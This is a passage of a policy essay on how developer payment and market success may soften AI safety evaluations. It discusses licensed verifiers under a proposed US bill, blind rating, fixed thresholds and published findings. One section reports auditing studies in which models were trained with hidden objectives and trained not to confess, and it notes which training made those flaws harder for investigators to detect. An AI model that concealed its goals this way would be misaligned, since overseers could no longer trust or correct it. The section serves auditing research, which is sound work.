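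Insurers currently seem more inclined to avoid these risks than to underprice them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. An AI insurer would therefore need its own evaluators. It would have good reason to hire strict ones, but developers would still have to give them access.

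### Licensed verifiers that developers choose

Lawmakers have mostly preferred another arrangement, in which the government licenses private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations, and each developer picks one and pays it. Fathom defends this arrangement in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, arguing that existing state laws only make developers publish their safety plans, whereas verifiers would test the products themselves, much as cars are crash-tested. Supporters also argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster than legislatures can update laws.

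The main bill in the US Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill's requirements depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
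| Spending on AI | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who evaluates | A third party that the developer hires | Also a licensed verifier that the developer hires |
| What they judge | Whether the developer followed its own safety plan | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The bill would therefore give commercially successful developers more scrutiny, but those developers would hire the people who carry it out. For the yearly audit, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but the auditor would still want to be hired again the next year. For licensed verifiers, the bill leaves most of the detail to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding, which the Commerce Department would have to write within 180 days.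 Applicants for a licence would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

Several provisions of the bill would make leniency riskier or harder to hide. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, whereas the companies in METR's pilot saw the draft a week early. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it found that a model the verifier had approved lacked adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make. Verifiers would therefore protect themselves by putting bad news in writing. The firms that assessed Microsoft's cloud allegedly preferred to pass it on in confidence. The department could also order a new assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. This could serve as a back-check, but the bill doesn't require random selection or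 a different verifier.

Other provisions work in the opposite direction, by making verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity could attract more organisations to the work, since few could survive such a lawsuit, but it would leave the loss of a licence as the main penalty for a lenient report.

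The bill's standard could also favour popular models. Under it, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that helps hundreds of millions of people has larger benefits, so it could pass with a level of risk that would make a little-used model fail. Weighing benefits against risk may be a reasonable way to decide whether to allow a model, but the verifier would be making that decision as well as assessing the risk. If the verifier's report stated the risk separately, readers could see how much the approval depended on the model's popularity.

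An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had the same basic arrangement but put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in charge of licensing, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Some in the industry objected to the draft's audits and data-sharing requirements (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But public companies do hire their auditors, and LawAI criticises the same arrangement for the proposed verifiers.

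Under Illinois' audit law, developers hire their own auditors. LawAI reports that Connecticut has set up a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without protecting it completely. California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in 2026. Virginia has ordered a study. A certificate that helps in court would help developers more if they have more users who might sue, so the most successful companies would have the strongest reason to look for a lenient verifier.

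Koivula and Tlaie note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for independent assessments in some situations. When they wrote in July 2025, they could see no suitable way to pay for these assessments.

Congress could bring the FRONTIER Act closer to the Gujarat model by having the Commerce Department pick each developer's verifier at random from the qualified licence holders, at a fixed fee. Random assignment would matter more as the number of verifiers grew. If there were only one licensed verifier, every very large developer would have to use it, and it could be strict without losing clients, as Moody's and S&P could with ordinary corporate bonds. Ten verifiers would get the work done faster, but a developer that disliked one's report could switch to any of the other nine. The bill calls for a yearly report on whether the market is "competitive and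 robust" and whether verifiers are independent of the industry, but more competition could make verifiers less independent as long as developers choose them.

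## Keeping success out of the judgement: blinding, fixed thresholds and planted flaws

Developers will probably keep choosing and paying many of their evaluators, whatever happens to the bills in Congress. Some safeguards can help no matter who pays, because they limit what evaluators know about the product or what anyone can change after the results are known.

### Physics papers without names

In a blind evaluation, the judge doesn't know who made the product, so they can't go easier on it because it sells well. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's name showed how much a name can sway reviewers, but it used a single paper. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2023), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors’ identities*, studied 156,015 submissions to 57 journals run by IOP Publishing, a large physics publisher.

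Reviewers at these journals could originally see who had written a paper. Between November 2020 and December 2021, 49 of the journals began encouraging authors to remove their names, but didn't check whether they had. The journals switched at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet. After the switch, authors anonymised 22% of papers. The researchers grouped papers by how often other researchers had cited the first author.

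| Earlier citations of the first author | Change in the chance of a positive review | Change in the chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4 points | +5.6 points |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8 points | −4.6 points |
| More than 100 | −1.0 point (not significant) | −2.2 points (not significant) |

Editors could always see the names, so the policy should not have changed which papers they rejected before review, and the study found no significant change in those rejections. The table averages over all papers, including the 78% that still carried names. For authors without citations who removed their names, the researchers estimate that anonymity raised the chance of acceptance by 19 points, assuming the policy had no other effect on the reviews.

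These estimates are imprecise, and the researchers found citation records for only 54% of first authors. Citations measure fame rather than sales. Nobody knows which papers deserved to be published, so the study can't show that the anonymous verdicts were more accurate.

The most cited authors were the least likely to remove their names, though 19% of them did. Smirnova and colleagues also describe a trial at Nature's publisher, where 13% of authors from the least prestigious institutions chose anonymity, compared with 4% from the most prestigious. A bestselling AI developer would have the same reason to keep its name visible. If only obscure companies asked for blind evaluation, evaluators could infer that any unnamed company was obscure. Blinding would therefore work best if it were compulsory, but that is hard to enforce. At IOP's journals with compulsory anonymity, about half the manuscripts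 still contained some clue to who wrote them, and the publisher estimated that full enforcement would take editors another 1,878 hours a year.

### Why AI models are hard to disguise

Many chatbots give their name when asked. An evaluator who needs an unreleased model, or access to a model's internals, has to get it from the developer and so knows who made the model.

A model's writing style can also reveal its identity. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a program to recognise which model had written a text, with very high accuracy. Even among four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, the program was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found it relatively easy to tell models apart, since each had its own vocabulary and style. People may be worse at this than trained programs, but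 professional evaluators work with a handful of models every day and probably recognise some of them.

A single AI model could rewrite every transcript in the same style to hide its source, but the rewrite might drop an important detail, such as a warning the chatbot gave before it answered. It might also fail to hide the source, because *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that models' answers differ in content as well as wording. The problem may be shrinking. In *Beyond Via* (2026), a program trying to tell which of four models had polished an academic paper's abstract was right about 60% of the time, and the differences between models seemed to be narrowing.

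The person who rates the severity of a model's flaws doesn't need to know whose model it is, although the person who searches for them usually knows. Somebody uninvolved could remove company names and self-descriptions from the transcripts, then mix the transcripts with those from other developers' models before passing them to the raters. METR, for example, could have used blind reviewers to decide which of GPT-5.4's successes to count. Labels can also sway AI raters. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) found that AI judges rated a poor cyber-defence plan much higher once it was labelled "optimal", and it recommends anonymising what such judges see.

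It's easy to check whether the blinding worked by having each rater guess, after giving a rating, which developer made the model. With equal numbers of transcripts from four developers, about 25% of the guesses should be right by chance. If 70% are right, the raters could mostly tell who made the model.

Blind rating also reduces the influence of fees, because a rater who can't identify the client can't deliberately favour it. But it can't recover flaws that the searchers missed or chose not to record. An evaluator with only one client at a time would have no other transcripts to mix with that client's, so several evaluators would need to share a pool of raters.

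### Thresholds fixed before testing

A company's own staff will always know whose model they are testing, but they can commit in advance to what result would count as dangerous.

Suppose a model is a borderline case, and there are three defensible ways to score it. Each has a 50% chance of putting the model on the safe side of the line. If the evaluators commit to one method before the test, the model has a 50% chance of passing. If they can choose after seeing all three results, the chance that at least one lets it pass is

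1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%,

provided the three results are independent. Nobody needs to falsify anything. An evaluator who writes down the method, the threshold and an example of each severity level before testing gives up this choice. That leaves less room for leniency whether the reason is money, admiration or dependence on the product.

A fixed threshold doesn't protect the measurement itself. Gujarat's pollution limits were fixed in advance, and the auditors simply reported readings just below them.

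AI developers also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the safeguards the company plans to use once its models have certain dangerous abilities. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold for a model's ability to help people develop new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Two days later it released the model Claude Opus 4.8 (Greyling, *Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026).

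| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help attackers make or obtain such weapons and use them | Replace scarce experts, so that a team no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Who it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
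| How much damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It said its arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. The policy's list of changes says the update "revises" the threshold to better match the threat the company is worried about.

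Two critics objected to the word "clarification". *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* says the change raises the bar. The main change does raise the bar, because a model could help attackers a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. But the new threshold is not strictly harder to cross, because it also covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far more destructive weapons.

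The change probably didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already decided that a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, was below the old threshold, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos on most of the biological tests. But it did better on a few measures, and Anthropic relied on the comparison with Mythos to skip expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

Nothing in these documents suggests that Anthropic changed the threshold to protect sales. But two days before the release, it probably knew most of the test results. A threshold that a developer can change that late gives little protection against leniency.

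Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending an earlier rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues that people should judge each change on its merits, and that it should be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons" but not hard to change policies in general. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July.

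A developer could keep this flexibility and still make softening visible. It could change thresholds freely for future models, but judge any model already in testing by both the old and new thresholds and publish both verdicts. Anthropic already publishes its changes and its reasons for them, so this would be a small step.

### Flaws that somebody planted

To measure how many flaws evaluators miss, somebody has to give them a system with known flaws. Blinding and fixed thresholds don't show that number.

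*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained a model to pursue an objective without revealing it. Other teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Several found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. A low detection rate can therefore reflect poor access rather than a lack of effort.

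Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or too much deference to users, and trained them not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the investigator, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

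With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many different opening passages, which the model under test then continued.

The results behind those averages varied widely between flaws. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified a hidden behaviour to do with animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users in only 17 of 64. Deference is close to the sycophancy that OpenAI's launch tests missed in 2025. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. With the best tool, the success rate was over 80% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, especially those with the stronger training against confessing. An evaluator's score on planted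 flaws therefore may not predict how well it would find natural ones.

Neither exercise varied how popular the model seemed. A researcher could plant the same flaws in two products, tell evaluators that one is a bestseller, and compare the reports. Planted flaws would also help to separate flaws that evaluators missed from flaws they saw but didn't report, which a count of published flaws can't do. If an evaluator reports 6 of 20 planted flaws and its test logs show that it saw 12, then it missed 8 and left 6 out of its report.

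Evaluators may work harder if they know flaws have been planted, so the flaws should appear in routine work at unannounced times, much like Gujarat's back-checks. The developer of an unreleased model would have to cooperate, and it could warn an evaluator it liked. Evaluators who could recognise planted flaws might also report all of them and still go easy on the real ones. Using only a few planted flaws gives an imprecise estimate of an evaluator's detection rate. If an evaluator finds 6 of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%.

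### Publishing the finding whatever the decision

A company can still suppress an accurate report or let its release plans influence the verdict. To make this harder, one group could judge how serious the findings are while another decides what to do and gives its reasons, with both the judgement and the decision shown to readers. FedRAMP did something like this when it attached its doubts to its approval of Microsoft's cloud.

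Anthropic separates these jobs only partly. Its specialists write up the findings, but its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement of how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. The officer also approves releases and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy, which the board must approve. Giving one person all these duties can keep the process consistent, but that person also knows how a harsh verdict would affect the release date.

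The policy's rules for outside reviewers are stricter. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic says it will ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company behaved during the review, whereas companies in METR's pilot could drop out unnoticed. But Anthropic still selects its reviewers, with the approval of a trust that helps oversee the company, and a review that the trust requests can be private.

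A company may also break a promise to publish. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of that model's risks and that it did not do so in time. Project Zero avoids this problem by publishing software flaws itself. A contract could likewise let an evaluator publish on a fixed date without asking the company again.

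Guaranteed publication matters more when nobody else has run the same test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public test results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. If that party left out a bad score, readers would usually have nothing to compare its report with.

Readers also need to know about the evaluator. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report state who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each covered these subjects, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (comprehensively).

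| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who they were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How they were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Only 3 of the 20 reports included any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and it was mostly about people hired to do the same tasks as the model for comparison, not the evaluators. The scores measure disclosure, so excellent work could still get a low score.

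An audit card would need to give the share of the evaluator's income that came from the developer and the value of any free use of its models, so that readers could judge whether a client's success mattered. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that such statements are hard to verify and take time to prepare, which small evaluators may not have. Disclosure also doesn't make anyone stricter. Most articles about rosiglitazone whose authors had conflicts of interest disclosed those conflicts, yet authors with ties to the drug's maker were still less critical of the drug.

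### The missing experiment

Researchers could test directly whether a product's success softens evaluators' verdicts by giving professional evaluators identical transcripts of chatbot conversations, some with known flaws. They would randomly label each transcript as coming from a market leader or an unknown firm. If evaluators flagged fewer flaws under the market leader's name, the label would have to be the reason.

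A real company's name would bring its reputation for safety with it, so it would be better to invent both companies and give one 300 million users and the other 3,000. Evaluators should be told to rate the flaw itself, not how many people it could reach. A third group of transcripts with no label would show whether the labels helped the market leader or hurt the unknown firm, as the version of the paper without an author's name did in the experiment by Huber and others. The transcripts could come from the models that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which have known flaws and play the part of a fictitious company's model, so evaluators might believe either label.

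The experiment also needs transcripts without flaws, to measure false alarms. Suppose evaluators flag 50% of the flawed transcripts from the unknown firm and 40% of those from the market leader. If they also raise fewer false alarms about the market leader, they are probably demanding stronger evidence before flagging its transcripts. If the false alarm rate is the same for both firms, evaluators may be reading the market leader's transcripts less carefully.

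The number of judgements needed depends on the size of the effect. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false positive, which correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula. To detect a fall from 50% to 40%, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

judgements of flawed transcripts. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target. A fall from 50% to 45% would take about four times as many.

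The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, as if 390 different people in each group had judged one transcript each. In practice each evaluator would judge many, and a strict evaluator is strict about most of them. If each evaluator judges m flawed transcripts and sees only one of the two labels, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.1, which is only a guess, the numbers are as follows.

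| Flawed transcripts per evaluator | Factor | Judgements per group | Evaluators per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 390 | 390 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 741 | 75 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 1,131 | 57 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 2,301 | 47 |

Having each evaluator judge more transcripts soon stops helping. However many each one judged, the study would still need about 39 evaluators per group, which is a lot for such a small field.

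The study would need fewer evaluators if each one saw both labels, on different transcripts. A strict evaluator would then be strict with both companies, so most of the differences in strictness between evaluators would cancel out. About 40 evaluators, each judging 20 flawed transcripts, would be enough if the label affected all of them about equally. The UK AI Security Institute alone has more technical staff than that. But people who see both labels are more likely to guess what the study is about and correct for it. The researchers could hide the purpose by also varying other details, such as the date of the test or the country where the company is based, and could ask the evaluators afterwards what they thought the study was testing.

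This experiment would test only whether evaluators treat success as evidence of safety, because the invented companies couldn't pay anyone or withdraw access to their next model. Even if it found no difference, evaluators might still go easier on companies that can.
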